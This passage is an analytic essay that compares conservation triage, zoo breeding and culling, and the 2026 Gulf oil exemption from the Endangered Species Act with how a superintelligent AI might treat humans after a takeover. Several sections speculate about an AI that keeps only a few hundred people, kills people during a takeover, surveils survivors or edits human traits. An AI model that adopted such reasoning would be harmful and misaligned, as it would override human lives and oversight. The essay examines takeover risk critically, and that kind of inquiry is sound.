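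The kākāpō still attracts donors. In August 2026 the Phoenix Species Project included it and the Chatham Island tāiko, a seabird, among its chosen species. Re:wild, the Bezos Earth Fund and other donors have pledged $200 million to the project worldwide. The Department of Conservation's *International investment in New Zealand nature* (2026) argues that work to restore the kākāpō improves the health of every native species that lives alongside it. Bennett's figures support the weaker claim that other species benefit, but far fewer than the same money could protect if donors let planners choose the species.

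### New Zealand's system and budget in 2026

The Department of Conservation's *BioInvest* page describes the broader system New Zealand now uses. Every threatened species has a plan that sets out the work it needs over 50 years, where the work should happen and what it would cost. The department sorts these and other plans into 33 programmes. Within a programme, it can rank plans by urgency, feasibility, uniqueness, contribution to the country's biodiversity and likely benefit compared with doing nothing. These criteria resemble the terms of the PPP, but the list leaves out cost, which appears in the plans.

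Iconic species have their own programme, as do taonga species, which Māori treasure. A popular bird may therefore get money without outranking an obscure snail. Funding iconic species separately at least makes it easier to see how much the country spends on species because they are popular.

The Department of Conservation's budget falls well short of its plans. In the department's *Public Speech at Lincoln University* (2026), its director-general said that it has about $360 million a year for biodiversity. The department's modelling suggests that it needs another $207 million a year, or roughly $40 per New Zealander, to prevent extinctions among 900 threatened species and ecosystems that require urgent work. An earlier estimate put the shortfall at $150 million a year. Moving from preventing losses to real recovery would take an extra $500 million a year. The department's *Annual Report*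 (2025) gives a more ambitious target of $2.3 billion in total for species to thrive. The director-general warned that the data behind the newer estimates have caveats.

The NZ Herald reported how the department would have used the earlier $150 million. About $50 million was for high-priority work, such as managing two rare birds and coastal dunes. The other $100 million was for urgent cases with no funding, including threatened plants and invertebrates. More than a decade after New Zealand adopted a ranking that ignores species' popular appeal, much of the unfunded work was still for small and obscure species.

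The 2026 budget cut the Department of Conservation's main funding from $716.6 million to $707.1 million, according to the department's *Budget 2026 overview*. The government has signalled further 5% cuts in each of the following two years. About $1.9 million of the yearly savings comes from putting off predator control at lower-priority sites.

In June the government added $14.1 million for predator control from a levy on foreign visitors, because a heavy crop of beech seed was about to cause a surge in rats and stoats. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) says some of the money will go to four national parks that are among the country's most popular visitor sites, and calls the native species there a drawcard for tourists. The expected surge is a good biological reason to act in those forests this year, but a rare plant that no tourist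 visits is unlikely to benefit much from the levy.

New Zealand has recently funded some less popular animals. Xinhua's *New Zealand to fund protection for two critically endangered native species* (2026) reports that the government agreed in August to pay for backup populations of Hamilton's frog and the white-bellied skink, a lizard with fewer than 100 left in the wild.

### The quarrel over triage

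Wiedenfeld and colleagues object to any system that leaves the lowest-ranked species with nothing, though not to deciding which species to help first. They use the New Zealand protocol to explain how this can happen. A planner who tries to conserve as many unique species as possible will pass over one that costs too much. They argue that anyone who wants no extinctions must make that an explicit goal at the start, because a ranking with a different aim won't achieve it.

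They also deny that planners face the hard choice used to justify triage. Publicity about a species in trouble often attracts new donors, so the conservation budget can grow. Extinction usually takes years or decades, which leaves time to raise the money. Almost no species is beyond saving, as recoveries from tiny populations suggest. They suspect triage appeals to politicians and donors partly because picking the easy cases produces a high success rate.

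Briggs (2009) states the opposing aim of recovering as many species as possible per dollar. Brazill-Boast and colleagues reply to the critics that "the alternative to strategic prioritisation is non-strategic prioritisation". Governments already leave many species without help, as the US accounts show, and a ranking makes those choices visible.

Wiedenfeld and colleagues are right about what rich societies can afford. The New South Wales figures support their view, since a state of several million people could cover all 368 species for less than $10 million a year. But a manager working with this year's budget can't spend donations that may arrive later, and a goal of zero extinctions doesn't determine which species should wait.

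Weitzman's mathematics gives some support to each side. The most efficient plan gives some species next to nothing if every step toward safety costs the same, but giving every species enough to keep it from dying out can be just as efficient if the last steps cost the most.

The critics also fear that ranking makes it easier to accept a small budget. A government can use a ranked list to spend less as well as to save more species, and the two governments' experience is mixed. New South Wales calculated the full cost, and its spending rose. New Zealand's department also calculated its shortfall, but the shortfall grew by $57 million in a year while the government trimmed the budget and made some of the savings at lower-priority sites.

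### Humanity's score

An AI that divided its resources this way would need a number for each term, and humans would score well on most of them. If the AI's industry would otherwise make the Earth uninhabitable, protection would raise people's chance of survival from almost zero to very high, so the benefit would be close to 1. The chance of success should also be high, since a superintelligence would know how to keep people alive, though humans could lower it by fighting back. Greenblatt puts the cost below a billionth of what the AI could eventually own. Humans would therefore rank high unless the AI gave them a very low value or had many better uses for the same resources.

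Weitzman's libraries suggest one way the value could be low. An AI would probably have a vast amount of human writing, and it could store human genomes and brain scans. These records and living people would then be like two libraries that share many books. In the formula for the two libraries, the shared books add only $J(1-p)$ to the case for saving living people, where $p$ is the chance that the records survive. If the records are safe, this term is close to zero, and nearly all that remains is $E$, the value of whatever living people have that the records lack. An AI that valued humans as a source of information might think $E$ was very small, while one that wanted people to go on living as they wish would place nearly all the value in $E$.

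Even purely biological measures could rate humans very differently. The US formula would give *Homo sapiens* the highest score for distinctiveness because humans are the only living species in their genus. A measure based on how long ago a species split from its nearest relatives would give humans a much lower score, since chimpanzees and bonobos are such close relatives.

Dividing by cost also favours cheap substitutes. On Greenblatt's rough figures, keeping people as digital copies might take an AI about a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth's environment. People living on Earth would then outrank stored copies only if the AI valued them about a thousand times as much.

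An AI's concern for other species could help or hurt humans. If it wanted to preserve other life on Earth, it would have to keep the planet habitable anyway, so preserving humans too would take less extra work, just as traps set to protect one bird species also protect another in the same valley. But Courtois and colleagues' version of the rule also counts the harm that one species does to others. Humans are the main reason so many species are in danger, so an AI that valued all species equally might give humans a negative score, at least at their present numbers.

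A good score for a species wouldn't protect all its members. Neither formula has a term for how many individuals die or what any of them want. The experts in New South Wales looked for the fewest sites that would keep a species viable for a century, and the project didn't help plants growing elsewhere. An AI with the same objective would protect a human population large enough to avoid inbreeding and survive accidents, which is far smaller than eight billion.

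## Zoos and captive breeding

Zoos manage animals in much the same way. They preserve species by keeping small populations, and they decide where animals live, which ones breed and sometimes which ones die. Some people imagine that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would similarly keep a few humans in an "alien zoo" or a "terrarium". How zoos choose and treat their animals gives some idea of what that could involve.

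### Which species zoos keep

Zoos don't choose species mainly by extinction risk. Conde, Colchero and colleagues (2013), in *Zoos through the Lens of the IUCN Red List*, counted the land vertebrate species in 837 zoos that share their records. In 2011 these zoos held 3,955 species, of which 691 were threatened. That is about 17%, compared with 20% of all land vertebrate species then on the Red List. (The paper gives 23% for zoos, which doesn't match its own counts.) The zoos held about 13% of the world's threatened land vertebrate species.

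Conde and colleagues then simulated zoos that picked species at random. For each order, a broad group such as rodents or turtles, a computer drew as many species as zoos really hold, counted how many were threatened, and repeated this thousands of times. Real zoos held more threatened species than the random draws in only two of 59 orders, the turtles and Australia's carnivorous marsupials. They held fewer among rodents, insectivores, salamanders and nine orders of birds.

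A newer count, *Taking stock* (Lennon, Pernetta and colleagues, 2026), found 106,240 vertebrates from 2,629 species in 113 zoos and aquariums in the British and Irish zoo association. About 21% of the species were threatened, and those species accounted for 28.5% of the individual animals.

| Share of species that are threatened | All species on the Red List by 2011 | Zoos worldwide in 2011 (Conde and colleagues) | British and Irish zoos, 2023–24 (Lennon and colleagues) |
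|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 21% | 27% | 31% |
| Birds | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Reptiles | 22% | 40% | 30% |
| Amphibians | 30% | 25% | 28% |

The Red List had assessed fewer than half of all reptiles by then, so the reptile row is less reliable than the others. Zoo mammals are threatened more often than mammals in general, but within almost every order, zoos held threatened species no more often than chance would predict. This is probably because zoos favor orders in which many species are threatened, but don't seek out the most endangered species within each order.

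Comparisons between close relatives give similar results. In *Mammal and bird species held in zoos are less endemic*, Martin, Lurbiecki and colleagues (2014) compared 165 mammal and 228 bird species in zoos with their nearest relatives that zoos didn't keep. On average, the zoo species were larger, lived across wider areas and were less threatened. Some of this has little to do with taste, because a species confined to one remote mountain is both more likely to die out and harder for a zoo to obtain. Lennon and colleagues add that if a zoo can't sustain a population or help the wild one recover, it may do less harm by keeping a common species, since taking a few from the wild won't endanger it.

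Most zoos also depend on what visitors spend, and Lennon and colleagues doubt that visitors would pay to see a collection in which about 95% of the species were invertebrates, as they are in nature.

Some zoos are moving towards threatened species. In Lennon's count, threatened species averaged 55 animals each and non-threatened species averaged 35. A few huge fish populations inflate both figures, but without fish the threatened species still have the higher average, at 27 animals to 23. Zurich Zoo plans to replace several popular animals, including its king penguins, with threatened ones over the next few years, according to *Königspinguine, Pfau und Co* (Helfenberger, 2026). In New Zealand, where the main wild population of Hamilton's frog has fallen by about 80%, 200 of the frogs are going to two zoos to breed, according to the National Party's *New funding protects rare frogs and skinks*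 (2026).

### Which animals donors sponsor

Many zoos let people "adopt" an animal by donating money in its name. These schemes involve real money, unlike the surveys in which people say what they would pay to protect a species. *Human preferences for species conservation* (Colléony, Clayton and colleagues, 2016) studied 10,066 people who adopted one or more of 29 animals at the Paris Zoological Park. The zoo presented the scheme as a way to support conservation in the wild and let people choose how much to give. They gave about €613,000 in just over a year.

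Colléony and colleagues measured charisma by how often people in France searched Google for each species. More charismatic animals attracted more donors. A species' risk of extinction had no detectable effect on how many people chose it or how much they gave, although the zoo displayed the risk for every animal. The jaguar got 1,479 adoptions, the tarantula 94 and the arapaima, a large river fish, 26.

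Donors also favored animals nearer the top of the website's list, which was alphabetical by given name. The two most popular animals, Aramis the jaguar and Adeline the giraffe, were the first two on the list. Position wasn't the only factor, since Azufel, a bamboo lemur, came next and got only 345 adoptions.

People who chose less charismatic animals gave slightly more each, as did people who chose animals closely related to humans, but the statistical model explained only 0.2% of the variation in gift size.

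Fančovičová, Prokop and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos*, also looked at animals that nobody sponsored. They used the records of all four Slovak zoos, counting a species once for each zoo that kept it. Sponsors supported 148 of 984 vertebrates and one of 71 invertebrates, an emperor scorpion. Being threatened had no clear effect on whether an animal found a sponsor. Threatened mammals received more money than other mammals, but for birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, extinction risk made no difference to the amount. Sponsors may have given more to threatened mammals because they cared about extinction, or just because they liked those mammals more. The threatened mammals in these zoos had a median appeal score of 2.2, against 0.6 for the other mammals, on a scale from about −0.8 to 5.

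### Recovery from a handful of animals

Once keepers commit to a species, they can greatly increase its numbers from very few animals. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, and biologists had caught them all. There are now more than 500, many of them in the wild. The Española tortoise, which went from 15 animals to over 1,500, recovered through captive breeding and release, as Wiedenfeld and colleagues describe. The Lord Howe Island stick insect has gone from 24 to more than 14,500, but the larger figure is for insects in captivity. Conde and colleagues report that captive breeding played a major part in 13 of the 68 cases in which a species' Red List status had improved.

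The black-footed ferret of North America shows how much management this can take. Biologists presumed it extinct in 1979, found it again in 1981 and set up a breeding colony in 1986. vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving conservation*, report that about seven founders have produced well over 11,000 kits, of which roughly 650 animals are alive today, some in captivity and some at a handful of release sites. (Several of these researchers work for Colossal Biosciences, a company that develops genetic technology for conservation.)

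Keepers choose which ferrets should mate by using a family tree to work out each animal's mean kinship, its average relatedness to the rest of the population. They favour animals with few close relatives because these carry the rarest genes. When a recommended pair won't or can't mate, they may use artificial insemination. About 140 ferrets have been born this way, some from sperm that had been frozen for 10 to 20 years. The species still has little genetic diversity.

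Captivity can also change a species without anybody intending it. Animals that tolerate cages and keepers tend to leave more young, while skills such as hunting or avoiding predators no longer determine which animals survive. Using kinship to choose breeding pairs slows this process but doesn't stop it. The longer a species stays in captivity, the less suited its members may be to life in the wild.

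### Species that never get out

For many species, captive breeding prevents extinction but doesn't lead to release. The Wildlife Society describes a review of 84 species, 40 animals and 44 plants, that no longer exist in the wild and survive only as long as people look after them. British and Irish zoos hold six such animal species, according to Lennon and colleagues: five small fish and the Socorro dove, of which they had 19 birds. Zoos and aquariums that share records through Species360's *Why Data Matters for Saving Species* network hold data on 39 such species.

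Zoo populations can be precarious. Wahle, Graßmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Passerine Birds in Zoos* that zoos hold about a third of all bird species other than songbirds and their relatives, but have fewer than ten birds for a third of the species they hold. About 15% of the threatened species are each kept in only one zoo. Larger populations are usually scattered among zoos. Conde and colleagues calculated that for most groups, managing more than 250 animals of one threatened species would take 11 to 24 zoos working together within about 2,000 km of one another.

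*Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) links the ageing of zoo populations to better husbandry. The study covers 774 populations of zoo mammals in Europe and North America between 1970 and 2023. Births have become rarer in many species while the populations have steadily aged, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Aging Zoo Animals Threaten Long-Term Species Conservation Goals of Modern Zoos*. Space is limited, so when animals live longer, keepers have less room for young ones and often prevent births. A population may gradually lose its ability to replace itself even though each animal is safe and well fed.

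Keepers can also start a rescue too late. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, went extinct after its rescue failed. Conde and colleagues contrast it with the orange-bellied parrot, which had better prospects after several institutions acted early and together.

### Killing healthy animals

A breeding programme is meant to preserve a species, which can conflict with caring for individual animals. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had plenty of animals with his genes. The killing set off an international debate, according to the University of Zurich. The reasoning resembles Weitzman's argument about libraries that share the same books. If a giraffe's relatives carry nearly all its genes, its death does almost no harm to the species, however great the harm to the giraffe.

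Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 of its 43 Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025 (Nuremberg Zoo, 2025). Their enclosure was meant for 25 adults, and crowding had led to more fights and bite wounds. Staff and outside scientists chose the animals based on the group's ages and sex ratio, and spared pregnant and nursing females. The zoo shot most of the 12 one at a time in transport crates. Two died under anaesthetic for reasons the zoo couldn't explain. Researchers received tissue samples and bones, and the zoo's lions and tigers ate the meat.

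The zoo had looked for alternatives for years. Its *Baboon Population Management* (2025) page says that since 2011 only two zoos had taken any of the baboons, 16 in total. Contraceptives that should have been temporary left females permanently infertile. No site in West Africa was ready to receive released baboons. A Welsh sanctuary had shown interest, but the zoo says the sanctuary never answered questions about its space and facilities, and that its director called the questionnaire insulting.

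The zoo could have sterilised the whole group and let it die out, but it wanted to keep a breeding population. Only 278 Guinea baboons live in the European association's zoos, and the zoo says wild numbers may have fallen by 20% in 30 years. It also argues that mating and raising young are central to a baboon's social life. Marcus Clauss, who led a University of Zurich policy statement on this question, agrees that adults without young lose "one of their most basic evolutionary drives".

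The Deutsche Tierpark-Gesellschaft, a German zoo association, defends the general principle in its *Stellungnahme DTG zur Toetung von Tieren aus Gruenden des Populationsmanagements* (2025). It holds that if a zoo can't rehome an animal or house it decently, the long-term survival of the population can take priority over the lives of individuals.

Animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint against the zoo's management (Shelton 2025, *Outcry in Germany as zoo kills 12 baboons*), and prosecutors later confirmed that they had received hundreds of complaints, according to DW. The German Animal Welfare Federation objects in *Baboon killing* (2025) that there is no concrete conservation goal and no prospect of release, so the "reserve population" may never live anywhere but in zoos. The objection is serious, particularly as the Red List doesn't yet class the Guinea baboon as threatened. The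 zoo replies that suitable habitat may become available one day, and a population that has died out by then can't supply any animals.

Whichever side is right about the baboons, they were killed because of a decision to keep the species breeding in a space that couldn't hold all the young. The zoo says that killing surplus animals remains an option. But the hundreds of complaints show that many people care what happens to individual animals, even when their deaths don't endanger the species. The zoo also spent more than a decade trying to avoid killing the baboons. Humans commonly care about both species and individual animals, but an AI could care about either one without the other.

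Keepers who care about an animal's welfare can still disagree about what is good for it. In November 2026, six department heads at Tallinn Zoo asked the city to replace their director, according to Daily Baltic's *Tallinn zoo staff seek director’s removal over animal welfare plans* (2026). The director used to think a zoo's value lay in the size and diversity of its collection. After consulting a welfare specialist, he concluded that many of the animals might be suffering in cramped conditions, and that the zoo should keep fewer animals and consider killing any that seemed psychologically broken.

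### How few people would be enough

If an AI wanted only to preserve the human species, it could do so with very few people. Conde and colleagues note that conservationists traditionally treated 50 animals as a minimum viable population. The Red List uses 250 as a threshold for very small wild populations. The condor and the Española tortoise both came back from fewer than 50 animals.

The main long-term problem is the loss of genetic variation. One measure of variation is the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, are different. In the standard model, a population with $N$ breeding adults loses $1/(2N)$ of its variation in each generation, so the share left after $t$ generations is

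$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)^t.$$

After 100 generations (at least 2,500 years for humans), a population of 50 people would have kept 37% of its original genetic variation, a population of 250 would have kept 82%, and a population of 500 would have kept 90%. Even seven unrelated founders would carry about 93% of the variation in the population they came from ($1-1/14$), though they would miss many rare genes. The model assumes that people pair at random and have similar chances of leaving children, so a real population would have to be somewhat larger to keep as much variation, unless its keepers arranged the pairings as ferret breeders do.

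Five hundred people are about one in 16 million of those alive today. At 100 watts each, their bodies would use 50 kilowatts, roughly the power of a small car's engine. Growing their food and running their habitat would take much more, but still only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI could preserve the species with even fewer people if it stored frozen sperm and eggs, as ferret breeders store sperm, or if it could make new people from recorded genomes.

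A wish to preserve humanity as a species is therefore compatible with the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people. A stronger wish wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI might put more resources into backup colonies and better records rather than into saving more of the people who already exist. Christiano's small kindness is different because it concerns what existing beings want. It would give an AI a reason to save each person, and keeping a representative sample wouldn't satisfy it. Zoos are good evidence about the effects of wanting to preserve a species, but much weaker evidence about what an AI with Christiano's kind of concern would do.

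### Life in the terrarium

People in captivity might be healthy and live a long time, as many zoo animals do, and they might never go hungry. But if their keepers followed zoo practice, the captives would lose most of their control over their lives. The keepers would choose whom each person had children with, or prevent some people from having any. They might move people between colonies to spread their genes, separating them from their families and friends. If a colony outgrew its space, its keepers might kill healthy people whose genes others already carried.

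Zoos kill surplus animals partly because they are short of space and money, but a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could build more room. It could also ask people what they wanted, which zookeepers can't do with their animals. Whether it would do either depends on whether it cared about individual people, because extra room and free choice do little to help the species survive.

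On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think keeping humans in a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people in it were happy, because humanity could otherwise have filled the stars with life. That judgement depends on how much weight one gives to future people. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today could regard a comfortable terrarium as a fairly good outcome if it had room for all eight billion of them.

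Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep happy humans, partly because they expect it would edit any humans it kept. They also imagine an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty, which might give people the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect that to happen, but it shows how a keeper could meet nearly all of someone's needs and still ruin their life. Zoos aren't evidence of what an AI would want, but they do show that keepers with good intentions can leave an animal fed and safe without giving it a good life.

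Release might not undo the harm of captivity either. Daily Baltic reports that Tallinn Zoo's director wants to rehome an ageing seal called Lielu because her pool is far too small, and that the zoo's collection manager agrees she should leave it. But her keepers fear that she is too old to adapt, and that living among strange animals would be worse for her than staying alone. People who, like their parents and grandparents, had spent their whole lives in a terrarium might be in the same position.

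## The 2026 oil and gas exemption in the Gulf of Mexico

Unlike zoo animals, the Rice's whale stands in the way of something people want. It lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, which produces about 15% of US crude oil, and government biologists think only about 50 of the whales remain. On 31 March 2026, six senior officials exempted the Gulf's federally regulated oil and gas industry from the Endangered Species Act.

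### The committee and its legal test

In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the partly built Tellico Dam in Tennessee because finishing it would have wiped out a small fish called the snail darter. The court held that Congress had meant the Endangered Species Act to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress responded the same year by creating the Endangered Species Committee, known as the God Squad, which can let a project go ahead even if it may cause an extinction.

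Earthjustice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the environmental law organisation filed for four conservation groups, sets out the committee's normal rules. The interior secretary chairs it. The other permanent members are the secretaries of agriculture and the army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The president appoints a seventh member from the affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes, and the committee must find that:

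- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives, and it serves the public interest;
- it matters to a whole region or to the nation;
- nobody has already committed resources to it irreversibly, in breach of the Act.

A federal agency, a state governor or a company seeking a permit can apply for an exemption, but only after government wildlife experts have concluded that the project would break the Act. A judge then holds a hearing, and the interior secretary has 140 days to report on the alternatives. If the committee grants one, it must also order measures to limit the harm, such as breeding the animals or buying habitat for them.

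The Act also contains a much shorter way to get an exemption. The committee "shall grant" one if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. Nobody used this clause for nearly 48 years.

### Three earlier cases

The committee decided three cases before 2026. In 1979 it refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress overruled it later that year with a clause in a spending law, and the dam was finished. The snail darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found other populations, and the government took the species off its list of endangered and threatened species in 2022.

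*Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reports that the committee granted exemptions in the other two cases. In 1979 it allowed a dam in Wyoming's Platte River basin despite the risk to whooping cranes. In 1992 it allowed logging in Oregon forests where northern spotted owls lived, but the agency that had requested the exemption later withdrew its request. That makes two earlier exemptions, or one if only lasting exemptions count.

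### From lawsuit to exemption

Under the Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife experts, who give their verdict on Gulf oil and gas work in a "biological opinion". *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal challenge to the 2020 opinion. In it, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that oil and gas work would jeopardise the Rice's whale, and it imposed conditions to prevent that. Environmental groups sued because they thought the conditions too weak. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland agreed with them, finding that the Service had underestimated the risk of oil spills and had relied on whale numbers from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The court cancelled the opinion, but delayed the effect so that the Service could write a new one before drilling had to stop.

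The Service published its new opinion in May 2025, and opponents filed two lawsuits within hours, one of them from the same environmental groups. In the other, a Louisiana court ruled in January 2026 that parts of the opinion protected the whale too much, but it left the opinion in force.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter to look for obstacles to energy projects, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A year later the Interior Department warned the Defense Department that the lawsuits could halt Gulf production. On 13 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a finding that an exemption was necessary for national security. The United States was then at war with Iran, which was trying to block oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

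A federal judge refused a conservation group's request to postpone the committee's meeting, Newsday reported. The meeting on 31 March lasted 15 minutes, according to *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a page from a group campaigning against the exemption. All six permanent members voted for the exemption. The national average price of petrol passed $4 a gallon that day, for the first time since 2022.

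### The reasons and the objections

Hegseth's finding (Department of War, 2026) is mainly about what would happen if a court cancelled the 2025 opinion. Regulators handle about 6,000 applications for work in the Gulf each year. Without a valid opinion, they would have to stop approving applications or review each one's effects on wildlife, and companies that kept working would risk prosecution. The Gulf produces about two million barrels of oil a day, and other sources could quickly replace less than a third of that. Government analysts estimated that losing Gulf production would raise the world oil price by 19–24% in 2027 and the US price of jet fuel by 28–37%. Seven Gulf refineries supply fuel that supports 85 military bases.

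These figures assume that production stops, which no court has ordered. Hegseth answered that he did not "need to wait to see" whether one would. He also argued that the lawsuits did harm even if the groups never won, because they took up regulators' time and discouraged investment. Chevron had told the Maryland court that regulatory uncertainty threatened its business in the Gulf.

The conservation groups deny that the committee had any conflict between whales and oil to resolve. Gulf production reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025 with the protections in place. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* adds that regulators had not refused any permits because of the Act. If that's right, the exemption would have failed the first step of the committee's usual test, because carrying on as before was an obvious alternative.

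The committee didn't apply that test. It held no hearing and didn't search for alternatives. In its order, printed in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), it says the national security clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, so the usual steps weren't required. The conservation groups reply that the clause governs what the committee must decide but doesn't expressly allow it to skip the earlier steps. Only the six permanent members signed the order, and the groups also argue that the committee wasn't properly constituted.

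The clause's wording favours the government on one point, since it leaves the committee almost no discretion once the defence secretary has made a finding. How closely a court will examine that finding probably matters more. If judges accept whatever reasons a defence secretary gives, one official can remove the Act's protection from any species that a federal project threatens.

### What the whale stands to lose

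About 50 Rice's whales are left, so each death removes about 2% of the species. Ships can hit them, noise from oil surveys can disturb them, and a large spill could kill several at once. The conservation groups say the Deepwater Horizon spill reduced the population by 22%, which would be about 11 whales today. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor, told Brown that Trump could become the first person in history to "knowingly extirpate a species".

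It is less clear how much protection the whale has lost. Hegseth wrote that the exemption would not materially increase the risk to protected species, because the oil and gas programme already includes protective measures. The committee's order requires those measures to continue. But Noe and colleagues, who advise oil companies, think that measures required under the Act are no longer enforceable, including whale protections that some companies found onerous. Part of the disagreement may come from the order's wording, which preserves the measures described in the programme that the fisheries service reviewed. It is unclear whether that covers conditions the service added afterwards.

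The Marine Mammal Protection Act also protects the whale, and it still applies to oil and gas work in the Gulf. Noe and colleagues point out that it has no equivalent of the God Squad. They warn that companies could face prosecution or lawsuits under the act if they drop their protective measures.

The estimate of about 50 whales dates from before the exemption, so it can't show whether the exemption has done any harm. Even a new count might not show this soon, because in such a small population one or two deaths from other causes could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

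### The courts up to December 2026

In late June the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' earlier challenge to the biological opinion as moot, because the exemption had left nothing for the court to decide. Steven Mashuda, a lawyer for the groups, said they would keep fighting the exemption in Washington (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

The Justice Department counted three dismissals of cases about the exemption, on November 16, 20 and 23, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). In the last of these, Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that Congress had required challenges to the committee's exemptions to be filed directly in the federal appeals courts. He did not decide whether this exemption was lawful. Other challenges are before the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which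 includes Louisiana and Texas.

A group of House Democrats also introduced the Protect Gulf Life Act, which would undo the exemption and restore the Endangered Species Act's protections in the Gulf.

### Whether care gave way to higher stakes

The timing suggests that people stop protecting other species once the sacrifice seems too great. Officials first used the national security clause during a war, on a day when fuel prices were at their highest in almost four years. But the war can't be the whole explanation, because Trump had told the committee 14 months before the vote to look for obstacles to energy projects, and he has made fossil fuel production a central aim of his second term.

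The whale's protections also seem to have cost the country little oil. What worried Hegseth was the chance of a much larger loss. Suppose a government values a species at $B$, protecting it has an ordinary cost of $c$, and there is a chance $q$ that protection leads to a disaster costing $L$. The government will keep the protection only if

$$B > c+qL.$$

Even if $c$ is close to zero, $qL$ can be large. A 1% chance of losing a year's Gulf production is an expected loss of about seven million barrels. Protecting the whale cost little, but officials removed its protection because of a possible loss of production. The case therefore gives reason to doubt that humans would survive just because sparing them would take few resources.

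Some evidence also supports a more hopeful view. The Act has been in force since 1973, and before 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions. In most consultations, wildlife experts conclude that the project can go ahead as planned or with changes. When an agency changes a project to save a species, the law has worked, but hardly anyone hears about it. The law made oil regulators consider the Gulf sturgeon, even though most Americans have probably never thought about it.

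However, exemptions are rare partly because projects that can't be changed are rare. In all four cases that reached the committee, the people behind the project got at least some of what they wanted, if only for a time. For the Tellico Dam, they got it from Congress after the committee had refused. Four cases are a small sample, and a biased one, since disputes that agencies settle earlier never reach the committee. The species in the first three cases have survived, so an exemption doesn't have to mean extinction. Still, the record is much better evidence that people will modify a project to protect another species than that they will give up the project.

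The national security clause is a particular weakness. Its wording hardly mattered for decades because no defence secretary tried to use it. A weak preference backed by law lasted a long time, but it depended on officials leaving the exception alone.

### What an AI would have instead of courts and voters

Rice's whales can't sue, and the groups that sued to protect them had to show that the exemption harmed the groups' own members. Their complaint describes members such as a retired marine sanctuary superintendent who looks for the whales on boat trips. Those members can vote, pay lawyers and ask a judge to overrule the government, but the exemption was still in force at the beginning of December.

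After an AI takeover, humans might have similar allies if several AIs shared power and some of them cared about people. An AI that wanted to clear humans out of its way might then have to bargain with the others or fear their retaliation. That would give humans some protection, but the AIs could also agree to exempt a project they all wanted, just as the committee voted unanimously for the oil and gas exemption.

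A single AI that held all the power would be in a stronger position than Hegseth, because it could decide for itself what its security required and nobody could appeal. If it saw even a one in a million chance that humans would build a rival and take everything from it, its expected loss would be at least a millionth of its resources. That is a thousand times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks would be enough to spare humans. An AI might care enough about humans to give up a billionth of its resources, but not enough to accept that risk.

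A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have to kill people to remove the risk, though. Once firmly in control, it could probably stop them from building a rival by watching them and restricting their access to computers. That would leave them with less freedom, but it would make $q$ very small. The danger is greatest during the takeover, when the AI might not yet be able to contain people and might have little time to look for alternatives to killing them.

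An AI's restraint would also have to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that a ruler sets a protection aside, the protection has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. An AI with stable goals might be far more reliable than a succession of governments. But if it reconsidered its rules as often as people do, relative to how fast it thinks, 48 years without using an exception would not be very reassuring. MIRI suggests imagining an AI that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a human. Such an AI would do 48 years' worth of human thinking in less than two days.

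## Species that people choose to eliminate or alter

The Rice's whale is at risk because it lives where companies drill for oil, not because anyone dislikes whales. Some other species are in more direct danger because people think the world would be better if these species disappeared or behaved differently.

### Why a preserver might edit what it preserves

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wish to preserve humans to be mixed with its other wishes, just as people's wish to preserve nature is mixed with theirs. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they cite jewel wasps, botflies and screwworms, whose larvae feed on living animals and cause extreme pain. They doubt that most people with unlimited technology would keep these insects exactly as they are. People might at least give the larvae an anaesthetic to inject, or make the adults lay their eggs in plants.

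An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still alter them. It might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the screwworm's feeding habits, and breed humans who had no music or never felt lonely. Soares had already claimed that helpers tend to reshape those they help. This argument extends that claim to an AI that aims only to preserve humans.

Christiano's arithmetic about jumbled preferences can be turned around to support this. Suppose an AI that likes humans has an opinion on 1,000 human traits, and has a 1% chance of disliking each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it likes them all is

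$$0.99^{1000}\approx 4\times10^{-5},$$

or about one in 23,000. A jumble of preferences makes it likely that an AI cares about humans a little, but also that it would want to change something about them. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and they also depend on independence. Disliking a trait is also not the same as removing it. People dislike a great deal about wild animals, so their behaviour gives some idea of how often dislike leads to action.

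### How sterile flies removed the screwworm

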